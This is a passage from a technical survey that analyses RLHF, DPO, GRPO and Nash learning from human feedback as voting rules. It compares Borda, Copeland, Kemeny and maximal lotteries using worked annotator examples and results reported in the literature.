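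In all these theorems, the size of the model is fixed first, and the responses are then chosen so that unanimity fails. If the responses are fixed first, a large enough model can give each its own reward, which restores unanimity. Nasipuri and colleagues show that a linear model with d features can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses, unless the responses line up in some special way. This guarantees unanimity only for the responses in the training data.

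### Spreading comparisons evenly

Changing the data works better than enlarging the model, at least in theory. If the comparisons all have the same length and point in all directions equally often, the θ that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss points along the average of the annotators' directions, each scaled to length 1. When every annotator prefers y to z, this θ also ranks y above z, even if nobody has compared the two. Hollender and Kraiczy prove unanimity in this setting for a broad class of losses, provided at least two annotators have different directions.

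For the three annotators in the earlier example, evenly spread comparisons would give a θ in the direction (−0.06, 1.00). Nearly all the weight would go to the second feature, which got none before.

Pairwise majority consistency still fails, because the average direction usually differs from the majority's. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the property is desirable here. With two camps, it would make the reward jump from one camp's direction to the other's as soon as the second camp passed 50%, and many developers would prefer a mixture.

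Neither condition on the data is sufficient alone. Training can easily make all comparisons the same length by dividing each difference by its length, but in the three-annotator example this moves θ only to about (0.68, 0.27), which still ranks c above the response that everyone prefers. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample in which directions are spread evenly but comparisons are longer in some directions than in others.

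Covering the feature directions evenly is the harder condition to meet. Text encoders commonly use hundreds of features or more, and the responses people compare may vary along only some of them. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest giving more weight to comparisons in poorly covered directions or collecting more of them, but leave open how many comparisons would be needed.

### Measuring the shortfall

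Nasipuri and colleagues take the data as given and measure how far a linear reward falls short. They add a separate correction, or *slack*, to each response's reward:

$$r(c) = \langle \theta, x_c \rangle + \varepsilon_c.$$

A linear program then finds the smallest total slack, Σ|ε_c|, that puts every unanimous pair and every majority in the right order by a margin of at least η. It also keeps each weight in θ between −1 and 1. If the majorities form a cycle, the method sorts the responses by how many majority contests they lose and drops the majorities that contradict this order. This never removes a unanimous pair. The program has a solution for any set of annotator rankings.

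With m responses, the total slack is at most about ηm²/4, and some profiles need half of that. The bound scales with η, which the developer chooses. Even when the slack is positive, a linear reward with the right order may exist, because the margin may be too large.

New responses have no slack, so a deployed model can use only θ. A second program therefore adds a penalty, with weight λ, for the amount by which θ alone misses the margins. A larger λ generally reduces θ's errors but needs more slack, up to (η + Δ√d)m²/4, where Δ is the largest distance between two compared responses.

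The team tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 questions, with 2,000 statements in all, and used a fixed sentence encoder to turn each statement into 768 features. The table shows how many pairs θ alone put in the wrong order:

| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majorities |
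|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Least slack plus penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The second program lowered the overall rate by 16.12 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from majorities that were not unanimous, partly because the programs are designed to match every majority, while the Bradley–Terry model fits vote shares and can go against a narrow majority, as Borda can.

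The gain on unanimous pairs is less reliable. When the team compressed the 768 features to between 150 and 500, the Bradley–Terry reward reversed fewer unanimous pairs than either program. With 500 features, it reversed 3.34% of them, while the second program reversed 5.07%.

These are also error rates on the comparisons used for fitting. Four statements on each of 500 questions provide 1,500 independent feature differences, and θ has 768 weights, so accuracy may be lower on new statements. Five people can also agree when the wider population doesn't. A statement that 70% of people prefer will win all five votes 17% of the time, so some of the reversals may not contradict a consensus in the wider population.

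### Finer features and cycles

More detailed features make it easier to respect unanimous preferences, but they also expose disagreements that no single score can fit. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study this second effect by splitting a reward model's excess loss over a perfect forecast of the votes into two parts. *Embedding loss* comes from features too coarse to tell some responses apart. *Agreement cost* comes from remaining preferences that don't fit any single score, for instance because they form a cycle.

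If the features distinguish all three responses, the excess for the 19 annotators is entirely agreement cost, about 0.0039 per comparison. If B and C have identical features, the model must give them the same reward. A single score then fits the remaining preferences exactly, so the excess is entirely embedding loss, about 0.0043.

Dong and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and judgments of chatbot answers. As the number of features grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. They conclude that a richer representation can make a reward model worse.

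A richer representation is assumed to keep every distinction a coarser one makes, so the scoring function can ignore the extra detail, and the lowest achievable loss cannot rise as features are added. If the loss is lowest at an intermediate size, the cause must be restrictions on the scoring function or imperfect fitting. Coarse features don't resolve disagreements either. A model that cannot distinguish B from C will give them the same score even if everyone prefers B.

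### Do large reward models have this problem?

Nasipuri and colleagues reported error rates for linear rewards on a frozen encoder, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a language model fine-tuned as a reward model reverses a unanimous preference.

There are two reasons to expect fewer reversals on the training data. First, a large reward model can have billions of parameters and learns its own features. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when trained on shuffled pairs, which suggests that such models can fit individual responses almost separately. Second, the constructions for polynomials and neural networks place responses at exact points chosen to make a particular kind of model fail, and responses in real data are unlikely to fall at such points by chance.

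The three-annotator example is more worrying because it doesn't require such precision. Suppose most annotators like long answers, a minority dislikes them, and the training comparisons seldom involve factual errors. The reward model could then learn a lot about length but little about accuracy, and score a long answer with an error above a short correct one, even if every annotator would choose the correct one. This is most likely with new responses, because the model has to extrapolate.

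A reward model can also misrank a unanimous pair because it was trained on too little data or carelessly labelled data. To check whether disagreement between camps of annotators is the cause instead, a developer could train one model on each camp and another on everyone, using the same number of comparisons for each model. If the separate models rank the pair correctly and the joint model doesn't, the disagreement is the likely cause.

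Such a test would be easier if the voters were written principles. As Hollender and Kraiczy point out, a model can judge the same pair of responses under each principle with few resources. With only a few principles, unanimous pairs should also be common enough to estimate the error rate reliably.

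## Building a chosen voting rule into training

Bradley–Terry training tends to rank responses by Borda score, whether or not the developer wants that rule. Leximax Copeland replaces the Bradley–Terry fit with a search for a suitable ranking, but smaller changes to ordinary training can also produce a different rule. A developer can change the labels, the loss, the number of reward models or the reward used to train the policy.

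### Majority labels

The simplest method is to change the training data, replacing several annotators' votes on the same pair with a single label for the response most of them preferred. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that the fitted rewards then follow the Copeland rule.

As in the Borda theorem, the fit reproduces each response's average win rate. After relabelling, every pairwise win rate is 0 or 1, so this average is the share of majority contests the response wins.

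For the 19 annotators, the three labels are C over B, C over A and B over A, so C now comes first. Because C never loses, the rewards stay finite only with a penalty, here (λ/2)Σr². The table also shows the trained policy at β = 1, starting from a reference policy that produces all three responses equally often:

| Labels | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
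| All votes | −0.21 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 27%, 38%, 35% |
| Majority, λ = 0.1 | −1.76 | 0 | 1.76 | 2%, 14%, 83% |
| Majority, λ = 0.01 | −3.39 | 0 | 3.39 | 0.1%, 3%, 97% |

C wins each contest by one vote, but the policy produces it at least 83% of the time. The size of C's lead in the policy's output depends on the developer's penalty and not on the votes.

Xiao and colleagues assume that every annotator ranks all the responses and that each response's reward can be set independently. Under these assumptions, the fit satisfies unanimity and elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Ge and colleagues showed that unanimity can still fail when rewards are linear in fixed features.

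The labels must also reflect the population's majorities, and finding the majority takes many votes when opinion is close. If a large population splits like the 19 annotators, about 53% prefer C to B. A majority of three random annotators would then favour C only 54% of the time, and a developer would need nearly 1,000 annotators on that pair to be 95% sure of getting the right label.

Many datasets have only one label per pair. Xiao and colleagues use this to explain why RLHF works well in practice although it violates many voting axioms. A single label is its own majority, so standard training and Copeland training are identical, and any response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest reward. They call this largely incidental because it results from annotation budgets. Unanimity can still fail, because if the labels on three responses form a cycle, all three get the same reward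 even though every vote on each pair went the same way.

However, this guarantee covers only the recorded labels, which may not match the population's majority preferences. Suppose each pair gets its label from one of the 19 people, chosen at random for that pair. B wins both its comparisons 30% of the time, C 28% and A 17%, and the labels form a cycle in the other 25% of cases. The fit therefore elects B slightly more often than C, even though C is the population's Condorcet winner. Also, when a reward model learns from many similar prompts, their single labels add up to vote shares, so the fit follows the Borda count again. For these reasons, the theorem probably explains little of RLHF's success.

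Majority labels also discard minority preferences. In an example from the same paper, three people prefer one response and two prefer another. A model that always produces the majority's choice ignores the other two people, so Xiao and colleagues suggest producing the responses 60% and 40% of the time. Their *preference matching* axiom requires the policy to reproduce the vote shares whenever one policy can match them all. Standard training can satisfy this axiom, but training on majority labels cannot, because votes of three to two and five to nothing produce the same label. A developer therefore has to choose between Copeland and preference matching.

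### A different loss

Another option is to keep every vote and change how the loss treats it. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose two smooth losses. If Δ is the reward of the response an annotator preferred minus the reward of the one rejected, the losses for that comparison are

$$\ell_{\text{Kemeny}} = \sigma(-\Delta/\tau), \qquad \ell_{\text{Copeland}} = -\tanh\!\big[k\big(\sigma(\Delta/\tau) - \tfrac12\big)\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2.$$

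The *soft Kemeny* loss for each judgment is close to 0 when the rewards order the pair as the annotator did and close to 1 when they reverse it. As τ shrinks, the total loss approaches the number of reversed judgments, so the best fit approaches the Kemeny ranking, which puts C first for the 19 annotators.

Unlike the logistic loss, the soft Kemeny loss levels off as a mistake gets worse, so its slope is almost zero for a pair that the model gets badly wrong, and training may never correct the mistake. An and colleagues prove what the best possible fit is, but they don't prove that training will find it. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no smooth loss can make the search easy in every case.

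The *soft Copeland* loss agrees with the majority on any single pair, but with three or more responses it does not produce the Copeland rule, because each pair still counts in proportion to its margin. When λ is small, the reward gaps grow until the tanh term levels off. The total then depends on the margins of the contests whose winners get the higher reward, which is Kemeny again. When λ is large, the gaps stay small, the tanh term is almost linear, and the best rewards are proportional to Borda scores. For the 19 annotators, the winner therefore changes from C to B as the penalty grows. The paper's proof that the method approaches Copeland counts a response's wins under the learned rewards instead of its wins among the annotators. A developer who wants Copeland can get it by training on majority labels.

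The paper's table of voting properties also needs correcting. It lists soft Kemeny as electing every Condorcet winner but not every response that most annotators rank first. A response that most annotators rank first beats every rival by a majority, so it is always a Condorcet winner. The table also credits the linear version of Kemeny with unanimity, which Ge and colleagues disproved. When each response has its own free reward, standard theory gives:

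| Rule | Elects most annotators' first choice | Elects the Condorcet winner | Unanimity | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | No | No | Yes | No |
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kemeny | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

An and colleagues tested the losses on simulated votes over five, seven or nine alternatives. Soft Kemeny came closer to the Kemeny ranking than the logistic loss did, and soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when the majorities were clear. When the votes came from a mixture of groups, soft Kemeny always elected the Condorcet winner, while the logistic loss often did not.

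The logistic loss also failed to recover the Kemeny ranking when every vote came from one underlying scale of quality. Borda and Kemeny agree in that case, so some of the gap may come from the way the models were trained. The experiments used no human votes and no language models.

### Borda scores as policy weights

Identity preference optimization (IPO) trains the policy directly on comparisons, using a squared error. Write h(y) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which measures how much training has raised a response's probability. The offline version of IPO, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, minimises

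$$\sum_{y \neq z}\Big(h(y) - h(z) - \frac{P(y \succ z)}{\tau}\Big)^2.$$

Holliday and colleagues show that with complete rankings of m responses by n annotators, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\eta\, \text{Borda}(y)}, \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{\tau m n},$$

where Borda(y) is the response's total points. The logistic fit also puts responses in Borda order, but here the points determine the probabilities directly. With an even reference policy and τ = 0.1, the 19 annotators' totals of 16, 21 and 20 give A 18%, B 44% and C 37%.

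Doubling every group of annotators leaves this policy unchanged, because η shrinks as annotators are added. A variant that Holliday and colleagues call Borda-IPO lets the developer fix η, so that each annotator who ranks y one place above z multiplies the odds of y against z by the same factor, e^η. With η fixed at its value for the 19 annotators, doubling every group raises B from 44% to 53%.

Under Borda-IPO, adding an annotator who ranks a response first never lowers that response's probability, and training on two batches gives the same policy in either order. The method needs one extra pass over the data to add up the scores. It has little benefit when each prompt has only two responses, because the scores are then just the two vote counts.

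### One model per person, then a vote

A developer can also predict each person's ranking separately and combine the predictions with a voting rule. In the 2019 project WeBuildAI, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues helped people connected with a food donation service build models of their own views about who should receive donations. For each donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and Borda count combined the rankings.

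In the same year, Anson Kahng and colleagues studied this approach, known as *virtual democracy*. They proved that the Borda count is likely to give the same result despite errors in the predicted rankings, while rules with pairwise majority consistency have no such guarantee.

A rule without a guarantee can still be robust in typical cases. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) found that in elections drawn from the Mallows model, Copeland and Borda gave the most robust winners and plurality the least robust. But in a contest as close as the 19-annotator example, a single wrong prediction about B and C can change the winner under either Copeland or Borda.

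*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) applies the idea to language models. The method learns a small set of shared reward functions and describes each annotator by a few weights on them. When a user sends a prompt, the language model writes several responses, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees.

The jury produces full rankings, which makes it possible to use plurality, veto and instant runoff, all of which pooled comparisons rule out. Only the order of a juror's scores counts, so a juror with large weights has no more power than one with small weights.

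Freedman uses instant runoff because near-copies of a response do not affect its result. B and C tie for the fewest first-place votes among the 19 annotators, so Freedman's version of the rule runs the count both ways. B wins if C is eliminated and C wins if B is eliminated, so the two share first place.

The test used simulated annotators from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with moral priorities that Freedman set by hand. The fitted models ordered between 86% and 91% of response pairs as the simulated annotators would. Juries of 30 then voted on responses to three questions under four voting rules. Juries from a single century elected the same response under all four rules in seven of nine cases. Juries drawn equally from all three centuries did so on only one of the three questions.

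On a question about gender equality, mixed juries most often chose the sixteenth-century juries' favourite response under plurality and instant runoff, but the twentieth-century juries' favourite under Borda and Copeland. Sixteenth-century jurors agreed with each other much more than the others did, so they probably ranked the same response first while the rest of the jury split. The experiment used three questions and invented jurors, so it doesn't show how often the choice of rule would matter with real people.

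Freedman also suggests replacing jurors as society's values change. If values move by at most δ per period and the jury includes people recruited over the last ω periods, out-of-date jurors add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the distance between the jury's values and the population's. Even a small distance can change the result of a close vote.

### Voting on whole policies

In the methods above, people or their models judge individual responses. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) instead uses people's preferences over whole policies. There are infinitely many policies, so a Borda count cannot simply add up the policies ranked below a given one.

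Their solution is to measure volume. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. These points form a solid shape called the *state-action occupancy polytope*. A person's Borda score for a policy is the share of the polytope's volume taken up by policies that the person likes less. The same idea extends approval voting and the proportional veto core to policies. The proportional veto core lets a group block a share of the options in proportion to its size.

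With one prompt and three responses, the policies form a triangle whose corners are the policies that always produce A, B or C. Suppose each of the 19 annotators values their second choice exactly halfway between their first and third. Always producing B then scores 10.5 out of 19, compared with 10 for C and 8 for A. A policy that produces B 73% of the time and C 27% scores about 10.9, which is more than any single response gets. Applying Borda to policies rather than responses can therefore select a mixture instead of a single response.

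The method needs each person's reward function, not just their comparisons, because a ranking of three responses doesn't determine how someone ranks mixtures of them. It is also hard to see how to apply the method directly to a language model, because the polytope would need coordinates for every possible partial text.

### Win rates as rewards

Finally, a voting rule can be built into the reward that the policy receives during training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces each according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. Many versions divide this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of two, the result depends only on which response has the higher reward, so *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) interprets it as a pairwise preference.

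Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, use comparisons from the start to train an image generator. A second model judges every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. This is meant to stop the generator from exploiting flaws in a reward model that scores each image separately. Such a model gives similar images almost equal scores, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into strong training signals. Generators trained on these scores drifted towards oversaturated or unnaturally dark images.

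The new reward raised the generator's score on a benchmark of 600 prompts from 61.3 to 69.5, while the best score-based reward reached 63.6. The gains were largest for logical reasoning and for writing text inside images. The lead was smaller on T2I-CompBench, which other researchers built (51.9 against 50.2). The win-rate method used a different judge from the score-based methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using win rates.

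The voting rule depends on what the judge reports. If it reports the share of annotators who prefer each response, the win rate is a Borda score against the group. If it names the response that most annotators prefer, the win rate is a Copeland score. For a group that contains A, B and C once each:

| Judge's report | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Majority's choice | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

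Wang and colleagues use yes-or-no verdicts, so their method is closer to Copeland if the judge has learned to predict majorities.

A win rate also differs from a Borda score because the opponents change as the policy does. Suppose the judge returns vote shares, training takes small steps, and there is no KL penalty or division by the standard deviation. The win rate starts as a Borda score, so B has the highest win rate at first and gains share, mostly from A. Once A makes up less than a fifth of the responses, C, the Condorcet winner, has a higher win rate than B and eventually takes over.

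If the majorities form a cycle, the policy may never settle. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that win rates within a group always add up to the same total, so one response can gain only if another loses. The average reward therefore cannot rise during training, and developers must measure progress another way. The paper also shows that, for groups of more than two responses, these rewards can push the policy in a direction that does not increase any fixed objective.

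The training method can replace a developer's chosen rule. Gao and colleagues trained a model to answer survey questions with the same spread of answers as a country's population. The reward favoured common answers but penalised repetition within each group of responses. With groups of two, GRPO cancels the penalty because it applies equally to both responses. The model converged on the most popular answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. When the team instead credited each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, the error fell to 0.08.

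A developer who aimed to match the 19 annotators' shares of first places would want A 37% of the time. By their formula, the developer would get A 44% of the time with groups of four and every time with groups of two. Training with groups of two would therefore implement plurality, which elects A, the Condorcet loser, instead of proportional representation.

Comparing every pair takes a lot of compute. A group of eight responses has 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Using both orders is worthwhile because *Think Before You Score* (2026) found that judges, particularly smaller ones, often changed their verdict when the order was reversed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training with a judge that compared pairs took about six times as long as training with one that scored each response separately.

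A method in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses fewer comparisons by comparing every other response only with one randomly chosen *pivot*. A group of eight takes 14 comparisons. The pivot's reward is its average score across all of them. For the 19 annotators, C wins if it is the pivot, and B wins otherwise. The rewards averaged over all three possible pivots equal the Borda scores, so using one random pivot adds noise but doesn't change the voting rule.

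### Comparing the methods

| Method | Data needed | Main difficulty | Rule obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | Several votes on every pair | Close contests need many annotators | Copeland |
| Soft Kemeny loss | Pooled votes on every pair | Training can get stuck | Kemeny |
| Borda-IPO | Many comparisons of the same responses | Few datasets have them | Policy weighted by Borda score |
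| Personal models and a vote | Comparisons that identify the annotator | Several responses and a vote for every prompt | Any rule that uses rankings |
| Votes on policies | Each person's reward function | Too many possible policies | Borda, approval and others, over policies |
| Win rates within a group | A judge that compares responses | Many comparisons at every training step | Borda or Copeland against the current policy |

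The voting rule is easiest to change with personal models. A developer can switch from Borda to instant runoff without retraining anything, and can check how each juror voted. With the other methods, changing the rule requires retraining the model, and a developer who kept only the majority labels would also have to collect the votes again.

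## DPO and Nash learning as voting rules over policies

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and Nash learning from human feedback both train the policy without fitting a separate reward model. The result is a probability for each response rather than a winner or a ranking. Holliday and colleagues therefore treat each method as a voting rule that takes the annotators' profile and the reference policy and returns a lottery over responses.

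### Maximal lotteries

When majorities form a cycle, no single response beats all the others, but a lottery over responses can still hold its own against each of them. Write m(y, z) for the majority margin, the number of annotators who prefer y to z minus the number who prefer z to y. A lottery p is *maximal* if, for every response z,

$$\sum_y p(y)\, m(y,z) \ge 0.$$

A response drawn from p then wins at least as many votes as it loses, on average, whichever response it faces. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) describes such lotteries as "probabilistic Condorcet winners".

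The condition also describes the best strategy in a zero-sum game. Two players each choose a response in secret, and the one whose response wins the majority vote collects the margin from the other. Rock paper scissors is the case with three responses whose margins are equal and form a loop. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that some way of randomising never loses on average, so a maximal lottery always exists, and linear programming can find one efficiently.

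The nine annotators in the earlier example of an unequal cycle prefer B to C by five votes, A to B by three and C to A by one. The average margin of a lottery p is then:

- −3p(B) + p(C) against A
- 3p(A) − 5p(C) against B
- −p(A) + 5p(B) against C

None of these margins may be negative. A lottery's expected margin against itself is always zero, so if it uses all three responses, all three margins must be zero. That gives A a probability of 5/9, B 1/9 and C 3/9. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Ranked pairs, minimax and Kemeny all elect A outright, but the lottery picks A only 56% of the time because C beats A.

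With the 19 annotators there is no cycle, and C gets all the probability because it wins two comparisons by one vote each. After the six newcomers join, B gets all the probability.

That change violated reinforcement when the rules returned sets of winners, because the newcomers' three-way tie included C. It doesn't violate reinforcement with lotteries, because the newcomers' only maximal lottery gives each response one third, while the 19 annotators' only maximal lottery is C for certain, so the two groups have no result in common. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, prove that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule with two properties, given a few basic conditions and an unlimited supply of possible responses. First, a lottery chosen by two groups is also chosen by the merged group. Second, a set of clones gets the same total probability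 however many clones it contains, divided as if the clones were the only responses. They also prove that no rule without lotteries satisfies both the first property and independence of clones.

Removing a response can change a maximal lottery only if the lottery gives that response positive probability. In the nine-annotator cycle, B has a probability of only 11%, but removing it makes C the Condorcet winner and reduces A's probability from 56% to zero.

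### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a *preference model*. It takes two responses together and predicts the share of people who prefer the first, P(y≻z), so it can represent a cycle. Training then looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

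where P(π≻π′) is the chance that a random person prefers a response from π to one from π′. When both players in this game use π\*, neither can gain by switching, so they are in a *Nash equilibrium*.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the Nash learning solution is a maximal lottery. Without ties, the winning share is 1/2 plus half the margin divided by the number of annotators, so the games based on shares and margins differ only by a constant and a scale factor. Each indifferent annotator should count as half a vote for each side. If indifferent annotators choose at random, choice data split their votes this way on average, but a habit of clicking the first response would distort the result.

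The paper also reports tests on copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, trained on 2,048 simulated choices between three colours. In one population, three in five people ranked blue first, but red had the highest Borda score. Standard RLHF produced red almost every time, and the Nash method produced blue. In a population whose preferences formed an even cycle, RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour, while the Nash method produced each about a third of the time. These tests confirm that the methods can follow the theory when there are three one-word answers and plenty of data.

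Munos and colleagues argue that a Nash policy is less sensitive than RLHF to small changes in the population. In their example, three groups of almost equal size produce a cycle, and the equilibrium gives each response a probability of about a third. Changing the groups' sizes slightly has little effect on these probabilities, but it can make RLHF switch entirely from one response to another. The argument holds for cycles but fails when there is a narrow Condorcet winner. If one of the 19 annotators moves B above C, the maximal lottery shifts all its probability from C to B.

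A second argument is that the preference model's target does not depend on which responses the generator writes most often. Under Bradley–Terry training, the order of B and C depends on how often the generator writes A, but a perfect preference model would always predict the same 10 to 9 split between C and B. (Nash learning also has a guarantee about average utility, which Halpern and colleagues review.)

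### The penalised game

In practice, each player also pays for moving away from the reference policy. The first player's payoff becomes

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi)/\tau\big),$$

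where P(y≻π) is y's chance of beating a response drawn from the policy itself. The formula resembles the one for RLHF, except that the reward is a win rate that changes with the policy. As τ approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches a maximal lottery, or the set of them if there are several.

The size of τ can change the order of the responses. Starting from a reference policy that produces A, B and C equally often, the 19 annotators' preferences give:

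| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Nash learning, τ = 0.008 | 1.6% | 4.6% | 93.8% |
| Nash learning, τ = 0.125 | 21% | 40% | 39% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 2% | 66% | 32% |

In this example, once τ exceeds about 0.114, the penalty is strong enough to keep A's share above one fifth, so B does not overtake C. A developer who wants Condorcet winners to come first therefore needs a weak penalty.

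### Training by self-play

The simplest way to look for the equilibrium is *self-play*. The policy writes two responses, the preference model compares them, and an update makes the first more likely if it won and less likely if it lost, with an adjustment for the KL penalty. The opponent improves as the policy does. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) introduced an online version of IPO that also uses self-play.

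Self-play can go in circles, for the same reason that a rock paper scissors player who keeps responding to the opponent's last move never settles. Munos and colleagues' method, Nash-MD, instead plays against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, π_mix, which is proportional to π^(1−ητ) · π_ref^(ητ). The next policy is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_{\mathrm{mix}})\big),$$

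where η is the step size. The latest policy converges to the equilibrium, so there is no need to store and average earlier versions, which would be expensive for large models.

After T steps, the KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). At τ = 0.008, the value used in the main experiments, this bound falls below 1 only after about 125,000 steps. Those experiments ran for 10,000 steps and used an approximate version of the method that the theorem does not cover. The proof shows that the idea is sound but gives little information about how close the trained models came to equilibrium.

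Munos and colleagues trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts and used PaLM 2, a much larger Google model, to judge pairs of summaries. The model trained by self-play beat an RLHF baseline 48.9% of the time, which is within the margin of error of an even split. A model trained against a blend of itself and a small share of the reference policy beat RLHF 59.8% of the time, and one trained only against the reference policy won 14.8%. They warn that the comparison with RLHF is not entirely fair, because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality. The preference model was slightly more accurate on test data, at about 78% against 76%.

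### DPO as a power of the fitted strengths

DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss but takes β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as each response's reward, so fitting the comparisons trains the policy directly. Let u(y) = e^{r(y)} be the *strength* of y in an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Holliday and colleagues show that the best DPO policy is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, u(y)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_z \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\, u(z)^{1/\beta}}.$$

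This is the policy that RLHF would reach with the same rewards and β. At β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO paper, DPO raises the strengths to the tenth power. For the 19 annotators, B is only 1.07 times as strong as C, but the trained policy produces B about twice as often.

With complete rankings and a uniform reference policy, DPO's probabilities follow the order of the Borda scores. However, the gaps between the strengths are not proportional to the gaps in Borda points, and a non-uniform reference policy can magnify this discrepancy. Holliday and colleagues therefore compare DPO with *proportional Borda*, which multiplies each reference probability by e^{η·Borda(y)} and is the rule behind Borda-IPO.

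### When a response moves up

The first test is monotonicity, which here means that moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability. DPO and proportional Borda always satisfy it. Nash learning satisfies it on every profile only if τ is at least 1/8 when annotators rank all the responses, or at least 3/8 when they may judge only some pairs. Munos and colleagues tried values of τ between 0.005 and 0.02.

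To see how moving up can hurt a response, add two annotators with opposite rankings, B≻A≻C and C≻A≻B, to the nine in the earlier cycle. They cancel out, so the margins stay at five, three and one. Now suppose the first of them moves A above B. A's margin over B rises from three to five, and the maximal lottery changes:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A moves up | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| After A moves up | 45% | 9% | 45% |

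If rock's win over scissors counted for more, players would be more tempted to play rock, which would make paper a better choice. Here A is rock and C is paper. Nash learning has the same problem at τ = 0.008, where A falls from 57% to 48%.

A strong penalty prevents this by limiting how far the other probabilities can shift. The thresholds depend on the largest possible total of the three normalised margins around a loop. If each person gives a complete ranking, one person's margins around any loop are 1s and −1s that add up to 1 or −1, so the average total over annotators is never above 1. If different people judge each pair, all three contests in a loop can be unanimous, and the total can reach 3. Dividing these limits by 8 gives thresholds of 1/8 and 3/8. Most preference datasets contain separate pairs, so 3/8 is usually the relevant threshold.

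The failure can occur without a cycle. Suppose nearly everyone ranks x≻y≻z, the rest rank y≻x≻z, and the reference policy favours z so strongly that the trained policy is still split mainly between x and z. If one more annotator moves x above y, the trained policy produces y less often. Because x usually beats y and z always loses to it, z's probability then rises relative to x's.

For the 19 annotators, τ = 1/8 is also high enough to put B ahead of C. A developer who chooses a penalty that guarantees monotonicity may therefore lose the main benefit of a maximal lottery.

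### When someone new ranks a response first

*Positive involvement* requires that adding an annotator who ranks a response first never lowers that response's probability. *Negative involvement* requires that adding one who ranks it last never raises it. Proportional Borda satisfies both. With m responses, a new annotator gives their favourite m−1 points and every other response at most m−2, so the favourite gains more points than any other response.

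Nash learning and DPO can violate both requirements at any penalty strength, even with complete rankings. Holliday and colleagues' counterexample for DPO starts with three annotators, who rank a≻c≻b, c≻a≻b and c≻b≻a. A fourth then ranks a≻b≻c. The fitted strengths, scaled so that b's is 1, are:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three annotators | 3.14 | 1 | 9.88 |
| Four annotators | 3 | 1 | 3 |

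The new voter raises a greatly relative to c but also ranks b above c, which raises b slightly relative to a. If the reference policy almost never produces c, only the comparison of a with b matters. Suppose the policy produces b about 59,000 times as often as a, a less extreme ratio than many in Holliday and colleagues' data. At β = 0.1, adding this voter, who ranks a first, then lowers a's probability from 61% to 50%.

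The violation by Nash learning is consistent with *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, which lists participation among the advantages of maximal lotteries, because participation for lotteries concerns the whole distribution. Let p be the lottery before an annotator joins and p′ the lottery afterwards. Without the newcomer, p beats or ties p′, and with the newcomer, p′ beats or ties p. The newcomer's preferences must account for any difference, so if one response is drawn from each lottery, the newcomer is at least as likely to prefer the one from p′ as the one from p. Their favourite may still be less likely than before, if the responses they dislike have also become less likely. Participation is the better test of whether someone would regret taking part, and involvement is the better test of whether support for a response counts in its favour.

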